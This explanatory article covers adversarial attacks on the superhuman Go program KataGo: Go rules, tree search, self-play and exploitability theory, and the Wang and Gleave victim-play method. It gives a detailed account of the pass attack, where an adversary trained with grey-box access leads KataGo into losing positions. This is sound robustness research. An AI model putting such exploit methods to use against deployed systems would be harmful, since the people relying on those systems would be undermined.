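# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs, and whether greater capability brings robustness

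## What is KataGo, and in what sense is it superhuman?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, published it in 2019, and Go enthusiasts and professionals have since used it to practise and to analyse their games. It plays ordinary Go far better than any human. In 2022, however, researchers trained a second program only to beat KataGo. The new program won nearly all its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it, by playing legal but odd-looking moves that drew KataGo into blunders people avoid. Go players soon learned to use the tactic themselves.

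Developers keep making AI systems more capable on average, and AI safety researchers want to know whether this also makes them robust, meaning that they perform well in the worst case, including against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. KataGo is a good system to test because it is so much better than people at its one task, playing Go.

The weakness lies in how KataGo judges whether stones are safe, so the rules of Go have to come first.

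### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, which makes 361 points. Black moves first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group. In the example below, X is Black and O is White.

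```
5  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  X  X  .
3  .  X  O  O  .
2  .  .  X  X  .
1  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E
```

The two white stones on C3 and D3 form one group. On an open board they would have six liberties, but Black has filled five. If it is Black's turn, Black can play E3, the last liberty, and capture both stones. If it is White's turn, White can play E3 to extend the group to three stones. The group then gains liberties at E2 and E4 and survives for now.

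An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured.

```
5  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .
3  O  O  O  O  O
2  X  X  X  X  O
1  .  X  .  X  O
   A  B  C  D  E
```

White has surrounded the six black stones, whose only liberties are the eyes at A1 and C1. To capture the group, White must fill both, but can fill only one at a time. A white stone on A1 would have no liberties and capture nothing, because Black still has C1, so the move is either illegal or self-defeating, depending on the rule set. The same is true of C1. But if Black carelessly fills A1, White can play C1, which takes the group's last liberty and captures all seven black stones.

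Players call a group alive if it can get two eyes whatever the opponent does, and dead if it cannot escape capture, even while its stones are still on the board. A group without two eyes can still live by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. Two enemy groups without enough eyes can also both live in seki, a standoff in which they share their last liberties and neither side can move first without losing its group. Much of the skill in Go is judging life and death many moves ahead, and KataGo gets this wrong when it has a cyclic group, a ring of its own stones enclosing enemy stones.

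Sometimes Black can capture a single stone, White can immediately capture the capturing stone, and the two could repeat this forever. This is called a ko, and the ko rule prevents the repetition by forbidding the immediate recapture. A player who wants to retake must first move elsewhere, ideally making a threat so serious that the opponent has to answer it. The recapture is then legal because the board has changed. The broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

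A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White also receives a few points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. Komi usually includes a half point, as in 6.5 or 7.5, which rules out draws.

Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer Go generally skips this step. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple rule set that suits programs, the score depends on the board as it stands, so a player who wants credit for a dead enemy group has to capture it. KataGo trained on variants of these rules. The researchers who attacked it used a version that differs in one way, by removing enemy stones stranded inside a pass-alive group before scoring. A group is pass-alive if the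 opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row, as with the black corner group in the second diagram.

Amateurs rise through the kyu grades, where a lower number is better, and then the dan grades, where a higher number is better. Professionals have their own dan scale, with 9 dan at the top. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones on the board before White's first move.

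### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the approach that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and extended to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in the position, the recent moves and the rules in force. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, also gave it some hand-built information, such as which stones have few liberties left. The network has two main outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. The value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

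The program could simply play the move that the policy output rates highest, and in some experiments it does. Normally it looks ahead first, with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every position along the way it picks the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

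$$\text{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of all positions the search has examined beyond that move, *P(c)* is the move's probability from the policy output, and *N(c)* is the number of playouts that have gone through it. The sum under the root counts playouts through all the available moves. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few playouts. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path. After the last playout, in most settings, the program plays the move that received the most playouts.

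Each playout counts as one visit, and the amount of search is usually measured in visits per move. With one visit, the program does no search and uses only the policy output. More visits make the program stronger but take more computing time.

Search can correct the network's errors, but the network strongly influences which moves it examines. In Wu's 2019 version, an unexamined move starts with a penalty of up to 0.2 on its value. If the policy output gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, and the other moves are about equally good, the search formula gives that move its first playout only after roughly 35,000 playouts have gone to the others.

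### How it learns

KataGo learns by self-play, or playing games against itself. Wu started the network from random moves and gave it no human games. In each game the program uses search to choose its moves, and the records then train the network's two outputs. The policy output learns to imitate how the search distributed its playouts, which is usually a better guide than the policy output alone. The value output learns to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples for further training.

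To keep the self-play cycle productive, Wu had the program mix random noise into the policy probabilities for the next move, at a weight of one quarter, so that it sometimes tried moves it would otherwise ignore. The program searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns (600 playouts at first, later 1,000) and quickly on the rest, which produced more finished games for the value output to learn from. A new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it.

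The network's layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, so Wu inserted a step called global pooling, which summarises the whole board and feeds the summary back in. He also trained the network to make extra predictions, including who will own each point at the end of the game. He reasoned that a win or loss gives little hint of where a game went wrong, whereas an error in predicted ownership shows which region the network misjudged. When he removed either feature in shorter training runs, the network took about 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength.

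KataGo's main training run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. This equals 513 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100), or about 1.4 years, compared with roughly 74 years for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Training has continued since on volunteers' computers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the 2022 KataGo network, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time. It had been trained on some 57 million games, and they estimated that this training took at least 15,881 GPU-days.

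### How strong is it?

"Superhuman" here means that the program would beat the best human players in ordinary games, played on even terms with both sides trying to win by playing good Go. People dispute whether the word still fits a program that a known trick can defeat. The evidence about ordinary games is strong, although much of it is indirect.

In Wu's own tests, KataGo played three matches of 400 games each against ELF OpenGo under different time and search settings. It won 239, 246 and 254 games, a modest edge of around 60 to 64 per cent. To compare KataGo with Leela Zero, a volunteer-run project that used the same general method, Wu sampled networks from many stages of Leela Zero's training and calculated ratings from about 21,000 games, which also included ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues summarise these results as wins over both programs, but Wu's main claim about Leela Zero was the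 narrower one that KataGo reached a given strength with at least ten times less computation. He also noted that the last several Leela Zero networks he sampled were well ahead of ELF OpenGo.

KataGo can be compared with human players through ELF OpenGo, another Go program. Searching 80,000 visits per move, ELF OpenGo won all 20 games it played against four professionals then ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world. KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo in 2019 and has improved a great deal since.

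Wang and colleagues used this to estimate how strong the 2022 KataGo network is at different visit counts. They used the Elo scale, which rates players by their results; a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games for each one lost. The top-ranked human had 3,845 points. They assumed that ELF OpenGo in its match settings would beat that player at least 90 per cent of the time, which puts it at 4,245 or more, and they added 150 points because Facebook's final version was stronger than the one in the match. They gave the original KataGo network the same rating, 4,395, at equal search.

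From there they worked down to the 2022 network without search, playing straight from its policy output. It had won 27 of 3,200 games against the original network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. By extrapolation, going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to the original network's rating. Subtracting both gives the 2022 network without search a rating of about 2,738. They then filled in the rest of the scale using games between KataGo versions at different visit counts.

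| Visits per move (2022 KataGo network) | Estimated rating | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | none; over 600 points above the top human |

By one estimate, KataGo becomes stronger than the best human player at about 128 visits (steps of search) per move, and its play beyond that is superhuman. At 512 visits, its estimated rating implies that it would win about 98 of 100 even games against the best human.

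The 90 per cent figure at the start is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues concede that a 20–0 record only supports a win rate of about 83 per cent or better at the usual level of confidence. Using 83 per cent instead lowers every rating in the table by about 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits is still more than 500 points above any human. Rankings on KGS, a server where people and programs play each other, provide an independent check on the bottom of the scale. Bots there that ran a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player, which roughly agrees with "weak professional". KGS rankings are noisy, because people play less carefully there than in tournaments and some cheat by using programs.

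A bigger weakness is that the chain depends on transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin. This works fairly well among players who all try to play good Go, but it doesn't hold for every opponent. A program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is a counterexample. The ratings are good evidence of how KataGo performs in ordinary games, but they don't show how it would do against an opponent who has studied its mistakes.

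### The match in Seoul, July 2026

A more direct comparison with a human came in July 2026, when the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) arranged three games between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world number one. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that the match marked ten years since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee had played without a handicap, but Shin took a two-stone handicap, which gave him a lead of about 18 points before KataGo's first move.

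Shin chose the handicap deliberately. At a press event before the match, covered by the journalist Son, he explained that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have given him the advantage. The time limits also favored him. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Even so, Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo can compute 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, far more than the few hundred visits at which Wang and colleagues already rated it above every human.

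Shin lost the first game on 17 July. He planned to avoid fights and protect the lead, but he did not expect KataGo's second move, a wide approach to his corner. He thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it also made a month of his preparation useless. In the middle of the game he lost a fight along the lower side, KataGo captured five of his stones in the corner, and he resigned after 245 moves.

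Two days later he steered the opening into a joseki, a standard sequence that professionals know by heart. It ran for more than 50 moves and settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. He then departed from his plan and, with his 102nd move, cut a large white group in the centre in two. He gained enough in the fight that followed to hold on and win by 4.5 points after 290 moves. In the deciding game, on 21 July, he kept to building territory and won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. The Korea Times reported that his chances of winning never fell below 95 per cent in a computer analysis.

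Shin won these games by ordinary play, using opening knowledge, careful counting, one well-timed fight and his handicap. The accounts of the games describe nothing like the trick that beat KataGo in 2022. The match therefore measures the gap in ordinary play between KataGo and the best human directly, without relying on a chain of ratings. Under these time limits the gap was around two stones, which is smaller than many had expected. Some analysts had suggested before the match that a human might need six.

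Three games are a small sample, and Shin said afterwards that he still could not confidently claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reported that he had never beaten a program of similar strength with that handicap in practice games before the match.

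## Why was self-play expected to produce players without weaknesses?

Before 2022 there was a good argument that self-play training should leave KataGo with few weaknesses. In self-play the opponent is exactly as strong as the learner and always tries to win. If the learner has a bad habit, the opponent can exploit it, the learner loses games, and training corrects the habit. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had already encountered the easily discovered exploits during self-play and become immune to them.

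Go also looked like a favourable game for robustness. In a follow-up study of defences, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that programs play Go far better than people do and that an attacker can use only legal moves. They add that playing well and resisting attack do not fundamentally conflict in Go, since a perfect player would do both.

### Perfect play and exploitability

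In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does in every possible position, and it may include random choices. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Let *u(σ, π)* be the average payoff per game to a player using strategy *σ* against an opponent using *π*, where a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

The minimax value is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does:

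$$v^* = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\pi}\, u(\sigma,\pi)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each strategy in such a pair guarantees its player the minimax value. A best response to *π* is the strategy that earns the most against *π* in particular, however badly it does against anyone else. Exploitability is what the best response earns beyond the minimax value:

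$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\pi) - v^*$$

If each player plays both colours equally often, the minimax value is zero, and exploitability is the best response's average winnings. It ranges from 0 for a perfect player to 1 for a player who always loses to the best response.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone, so that player's exploitability is 0. If a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.25 a game. Always playing rock would gain nothing and always playing scissors would lose 0.25, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

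Constant paper loses every game to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player it exploits. Constant scissors in turn loses to that player. The three strategies form a loop, which game theorists call non-transitivity. An exploiter can therefore be very weak in general, as the adversary that beats KataGo is.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that researchers have calculated it for one form of two-player poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, whereas Go has about 10<sup>170</sup>. For larger games, researchers use a lower bound, which is the average score of any actual opponent against the player. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent that wins 90 per cent of its games, playing both colours equally, averages 0.9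 − 0.1 = 0.8 a game, so the player's exploitability is at least 0.8.

Exploitability, which measures how a player does against the best possible opponent, can give a very strong Go player the same score as a beginner. Half-point komi rules out draws, so with perfect play one colour must win. If a player always answers the same position the same way, and throws away a won game in even one line of play that an opponent can reach, the best opponent will steer into that line every time and win every game. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play at Go is out of reach. They wanted to know how hard the weak spots were to find, so they measured how much computation the adversary used as well as its win rate.

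Timbers and colleagues found a small example of the same problem in Leduc poker, a simplified version of the card game. Always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from a few rounds of a standard poker algorithm has a nearly identical 1.01. Their learning program still had more difficulty exploiting the second strategy.

### Why self-play should converge

The simplest form of self-play is to keep finding a strategy that beats the current one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that does this switches from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock, so it makes no lasting progress.

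A different procedure, called fictitious play, avoids this. The mathematician George Brown described it in 1951, and Heinrich and colleagues extended it in 2015 to games with many successive moves. In each round the learner finds the best response to the average of all past play, instead of to the latest opponent. Starting from rock, and switching whenever two moves are equally good, the learner plays rock once, paper twice, then scissors, rock and paper three times each. After these twelve rounds it has played four rocks, five papers and three scissors. The best response to that mixture gains only 1/12 of a point per game, and this gain keeps shrinking as play continues. The average strategy converges to the unexploitable one, but the latest strategy never does, because in every round the learner plays one fixed move.

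Go should be easier for self-play than games with hidden information, such as poker, because both players see the whole board and neither has to randomise to stay unpredictable. According to the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games like Go, while in games with hidden information it can cycle between strategies and produce ones that are easy to exploit. It converges in Go because a learner that visits every position will learn who wins in the final ones, then use that to judge the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board. A player that judges every position correctly has no weaknesses to exploit.

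### Where real training departs from the theory

The proof assumes that the learner visits every position, and KataGo has visited almost none. The 57 million games behind the 2022 KataGo network, even at 300 moves each, contain fewer than 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> positions. Wang and colleagues put the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>172</sup>. The positions in the sample are also the ones that two copies of KataGo tend to reach when they play each other. Wu's random noise makes the program try an unusual move now and then, but these moves rarely combine into a long, unusual plan.

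The proof also assumes that the learner can store a separate, exact judgement for each position. KataGo's network instead generalises from positions it has seen to positions it has not. This makes it strong, but it also means that one wrong generalisation can affect a whole family of positions. If that family is rare in self-play, the training data contain little to correct the error.

The most serious gap is that both players use the same network. If it wrongly rates some kind of surrounded group as safe, the attacking side has no reason to try to capture the group and the defending side has no reason to protect it. The group stays on the board and counts as alive when the game ends, so the game enters the training data as an example of a safe group. The error puts neither side at a disadvantage, and training can even reinforce it. Fictitious play would not automatically fix this, because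 averaging over past versions helps only if at least one of them, or the search for a best response, finds the attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect something similar. They found that cyclic attacks also worked on a program with a different network design, which left the self-play process as a likely cause. They suggest that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck with a way of judging groups that fails on rings. This hypothesis is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and have not demonstrated it.

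### Do loops disappear among strong players?

Whether shared blind spots matter depends partly on how common loops like rock-paper-scissors are among good Go players. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, set out the general problem. They proved that any game between pairs of agents splits into the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part each agent *v* has a rating *f(v)*, and the expected result is the difference:

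$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In the cyclic part of a game, every agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, so no agent is better than any other overall. In the disc game, for example, agents are points on a disc, and each beats those within half a turn of it in one direction. A learner that keeps changing to beat its current self circles the disc forever.

They argue that self-play makes progress only where a program that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in the transitive part of a game but not in the cyclic part. They don't claim that Go is highly cyclic, and they cite it as a game where self-play works well. But they warn that tests against a limited set of players can mislead. Someone who has only seen rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better move. Similarly, a program that seems to beat everything in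 its pool may be part of a cycle that includes programs outside the pool. KataGo's ratings come from a limited pool like this.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become less common as skill rises. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing how common loops are at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in loops, and narrow near perfect play, where results depend almost entirely on skill. If this is right, a strong enough program can improve by playing itself with little risk of cycling between strategies, and training against a large, varied population of opponents matters mostly at lower skill levels.

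Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the wide part exists. On a Go board, each player can use half the points to signal an identity by where the stones go, without yet deciding the game. The strategies specify in advance which identity should win, and the other player then loses on purpose, by resigning if necessary. Each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way, which gives enough identities to arrange at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in a single loop, each beating the next. These strategies make no sense as ways to play Go, and the researchers place them well below the strong players.

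The evidence that the strongest players rarely form loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is experimental, and for Go it is thin. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) tested about 1,000 agents per game, built from standard search programs with different search settings and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. It measured how many agents at each level of strength were in loops. All the real-world games tested had the spinning-top shape, with loops most common at middling strength and rarer above and below. But Go was tested on a 3×3 board, and some loops remained there even among the strongest agents. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, later found the same pattern in that game.

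These samples leave out adversaries, a gap that matters for KataGo. Apart from the deliberate losers, the agents in the Go experiment were general-purpose players, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent.

Wang and colleagues count their result as evidence against the expectation that comparisons involving very strong players are mostly transitive. It is certainly evidence against the simplest version of the spinning-top theory, which sorts strategies into layers so that everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A loop can't cross layers, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs who beat the adversary would all have to share one. But Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games don't divide so neatly. Their looser version compares whole groups of strategies, so an upset between two individuals doesn't refute it. They could also reply that KataGo is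 still a long way from perfect play. But then the theory doesn't help much in judging whether a particular superhuman program is safe from attack, because nobody knows how close to perfect play it has to be.

### Earlier warnings

Go programs had known weaknesses well before 2022, and self-play had not removed them. Wang and colleagues list several, drawing largely on conversations with Wu. Even with thousands of playouts per move, programs misjudged ladders, which beginners learn to read early. A ladder is a chase in which each side has only one way to continue, and it runs diagonally across the board until it hits the edge or other stones, often dozens of moves later. Programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was one move from capture, which an intermediate player would see at once, and they made mistakes in some extremely complicated openings.

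KataGo's developers dealt with these problems by hand. They gave the network direct information about ladders and liberties, and added a large collection of opening variations to its training. This works only for weaknesses that somebody has noticed. Rings of stones are also on the list, but Wang and colleagues learned of that problem only after their adversary found it, and until then nobody knew that a player could exploit it consistently.

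Wang and colleagues do not include Lee Sedol's single win over AlphaGo in 2016 in the list. In the fourth game of the match, AlphaGo went badly wrong after Lee's 78th move, a wedge in the centre, and lost. The game showed that a program could misjudge a position that a human had read better. This is different evidence from a trick that a weak player can repeat, because Lee was playing strong, ordinary Go, won in this way once, and lost the next game. AlphaGo had also learned partly from human games, so it was not a pure product of self-play.

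The first demonstration of that kind was *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked programs that controlled simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests, including a football penalty shoot-out and a bout in a round arena. The victims had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. This is closer to fictitious play than training against the latest version alone, but adversaries trained against the fixed victims still beat them. The result is limited because the victims were worse than humans at their tasks. Wang and colleagues also note that in such environments an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. In Go, the victim would have to choose a bad move.

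Timbers and colleagues applied the method to Go in work that first appeared in 2020. They fixed the victim, which turns the game into a one-player learning problem, and trained a program that used the victim's own policy output to predict its replies. In games small enough to compute an exact best response, the trained program achieved about 95 to 99.9 per cent of what that response would earn against strategies close to equilibrium.

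The two Go agents tested were trained in the manner of AlphaZero and differed in how their value outputs were trained. One beat the other in about 77 per cent of their games. With the agents using 800 search steps per move, a responder trained to exploit them won roughly 40 per cent of games against the stronger agent and 20 per cent against the weaker one, so a developer who chose the stronger agent would have chosen the one that was easier to exploit. But these win rates greatly underestimated how exploitable the agents were. When the researchers trained the responder first against an agent using one search step and then raised the number in stages to 800, its win rate rose to around 90 per cent. Because the estimates depend so much on the training schedule, they don't reliably show which agent is easier to exploit.

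Wang and colleagues estimated from the original paper's plots that the responder won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero at 800 visits. They also estimated that AlphaZero at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. That strength made the result the closest thing to a warning about KataGo. But outsiders could not examine AlphaZero, a private DeepMind program, and the original paper gives win rates without describing how the responder won.

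Lan and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo at about the same time as Wang and colleagues, but by altering positions instead of training an opponent. They looked for two extra moves that, when added to a position, made KataGo play badly if it searched fewer than 50 visits. With 800 visits, KataGo estimated nearly the same winning chances with and without the added moves, so the true value of the position had probably changed little.

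Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. The altered move history shown to the network implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move, and an attacker who could force moves on the opponent would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection is fair if the question is whether someone can beat KataGo in a game, but the result still shows that the network gave inconsistent answers to nearly equivalent positions. Because KataGo used so few visits, though, the result applies to play below or near the level of the best humans.

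Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that Black can win simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the time. This position has the same limitation, since nothing like it would come up in a real game. For the attack on KataGo they therefore adopted Gleave and colleagues' set-up, in which the adversary controls only its own moves and has to lead the victim into trouble from the start of the game.

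## How was a program trained to beat KataGo?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues published the first version of the attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022) and extended it in the paper's 2023 version. They modified KataGo's own training code so that a new program, the adversary, played a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of playing itself. The adversary learned only how to beat the victim.

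### What counts as an attack

The adversary could make only legal moves. Unlike an ordinary opponent, it had grey-box access to the victim, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output but could not see the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access, and KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker could get more information than the adversary had. The victim was frozen, as programs commonly are after release, so it did not learn from its losses.

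Beating KataGo doesn't by itself expose a particular weakness, because a version of KataGo trained for longer would also beat the current one. This is a second reason to count the compute used to train the adversary as well as its wins.

An adversary trained with little compute could still beat KataGo through ordinary skill, if somebody found a much more efficient way to train a Go program. Wang and colleagues would call that an advance in computer Go and would hesitate to call it an attack. So they also looked for non-transitivity, a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. General strength can't explain such a loop, so the adversary must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

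### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues call their training procedure victim-play. It works like self-play, except that the adversary plays against the victim, KataGo, and learns only from positions on its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, it would be learning to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and running it once took roughly a fiftieth of the computation. The adversary searched 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues switched off several features that make KataGo more flexible for teaching people, such as handicap games and random komi. About a third of the training games used the full 19×19 board, and the rest used smaller boards, down to 7×7.

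The network started from random weights because copying KataGo's weights would have broken the grey-box restriction. The team also expected a random start to push the adversary towards finding weaknesses, whereas a copy might become a slightly better KataGo. But a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and if it loses every game, it can't learn from the results which moves were better. KataGo's extra predictions, such as who will own each point, helped because the network can learn from them even when it loses.

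Wang and colleagues also made the early games easier with a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims. The KataGo project has published networks from throughout its training, so they began with an older one and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. The first run went through six networks, ending with the 2022 KataGo network. None of them used search.

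For a later run, the researchers began training the adversary against a much earlier victim, a 6-block KataGo network, and worked through eleven networks up to the 2022 one. They then kept that network as the victim and raised its search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary had to win more than 75 per cent of its games before each increase.

The last steps took a lot of computation, because KataGo had to search before every move it made in the training games. The later run used 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training but played less than 2 per cent as many games.

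### Searching against a known opponent

In self-play, a program's search assumes that the opponent will choose moves the way the program itself would, which is reasonable because the opponent is a copy. That assumption would be a mistake in victim-play, because the adversary's network plays very differently from KataGo. Wang and colleagues changed the search to predict the victim's moves with the victim's own network, and they call the result Adversarial MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search).

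When it is the adversary's turn, the search picks a move with the KataGo formula given earlier, which adds a move's average value to a bonus for promising moves with few playouts. The policy probability *P* now comes from the adversary's network. The averages *V* and counts *N* are weighted, so some positions can count more than others.

When it is the victim's turn at a position *x* in the tree, the formula does not apply. In the sample variant, A-MCTS-S, the search draws a move at random from the victim's policy output *π<sup>v</sup>*:

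$$\text{next}(x) \sim \pi^{v}(x)$$

If the victim's policy gives a move a probability of 0.6, the search follows that move 60 per cent of the time. This perfectly models KataGo playing without search. A refinement called A-MCTS-S++ averages the victim's policy over rotations and reflections of the board, because KataGo does so by default.

The sample variant underestimates a victim that uses search. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, fixes this by running the victim's own tree search at each of the victim's turns and following the move it selects.

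An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The adversary is choosing between moves A and B after nine playouts, and every position has equal weight.

| Move | Average value *V* | Policy probability *P* | Playouts *N* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.30 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.58 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.45 + 1.1 × 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.78 |

The next playout follows B, and then it is KataGo's turn. Suppose KataGo's policy output gives passing a probability of 0.6 and capturing an enemy stone 0.4. The sample variant draws a move at random using these probabilities, say the pass. The resulting position is not yet in the tree, so the search adds it and runs the adversary's network, which estimates a 0.90 chance of winning. The average for B rises from 0.45 to (3 × 0.45 + 0.90)/4 = 0.56, and the search will keep returning to B.

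The recursive variant would run KataGo's search at that point. If the search finds that passing loses the game, KataGo chooses the capture, and the adversary's network might then estimate only a 0.10 chance of winning. The average for B falls to 0.36. After one more playout like this, A has the higher score, so the adversary's search explores A. The sample variant would have chosen B, which works only if KataGo doesn't search.

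This accuracy requires much more computation. At each of the victim's turns, the sample variant runs the victim's network once, whereas the recursive variant runs a whole search, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim uses 4,096, choosing one move could take about 2.5 million runs of the victim's network. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sample variant and used the recursive one for tests.

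Simulating only part of the victim's search is a compromise that takes less computation. A Go expert on the team examined 50 games in which the adversary from the later run played KataGo at a million visits. The adversary lost nine of them, five after reaching a winning position. The recursive variant found the right move in all five positions, needing 10 simulated visits in two of them, 100 in a third, and 10,000 and 100,000 in the other two. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each adversary move, far fewer than the million KataGo uses for each of its own.

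Timbers and colleagues had already used the victim's policy in this way, and Wang and colleagues say their method is not a major conceptual breakthrough. One critic objected on Twitter that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can leave a player exploitable. Wang's team replied that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail.

### The pass attack

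The first training run produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, which is 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It would have taken less than a day on the 28 chips that Wu used in 2019.

The adversary takes a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with the weak stones still on the board.

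The 6×6 position below is an invented, simplified version. KataGo plays Black (X), the adversary plays White (O), and it is Black's turn.

```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  O  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  X  X  X  X  X  .
2  O  O  O  O  X  .
1  .  O  .  O  X  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F
```

White's corner is alive because it has two eyes, at A1 and C1. The white stone on C5 has no realistic chance of surviving, so human players would agree it is dead and count everything outside the corner as Black's. Black would win 28 to 8, before komi.

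If both players pass now, Tromp–Taylor scoring gives a different result. The 20 empty points outside the corner form one connected area that touches both black stones and the white stone on C5, so they count for neither player. Black scores only its seven stones. White scores nine points, seven for stones and two for eyes, and komi adds to its lead. If Black spends a few moves capturing C5 before passing, Black wins easily.

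The experiment's exception for pass-alive groups does not help Black here. Given unlimited moves in a row, White could fill the open area and capture the black wall, so the stone at C5 stays on the board.

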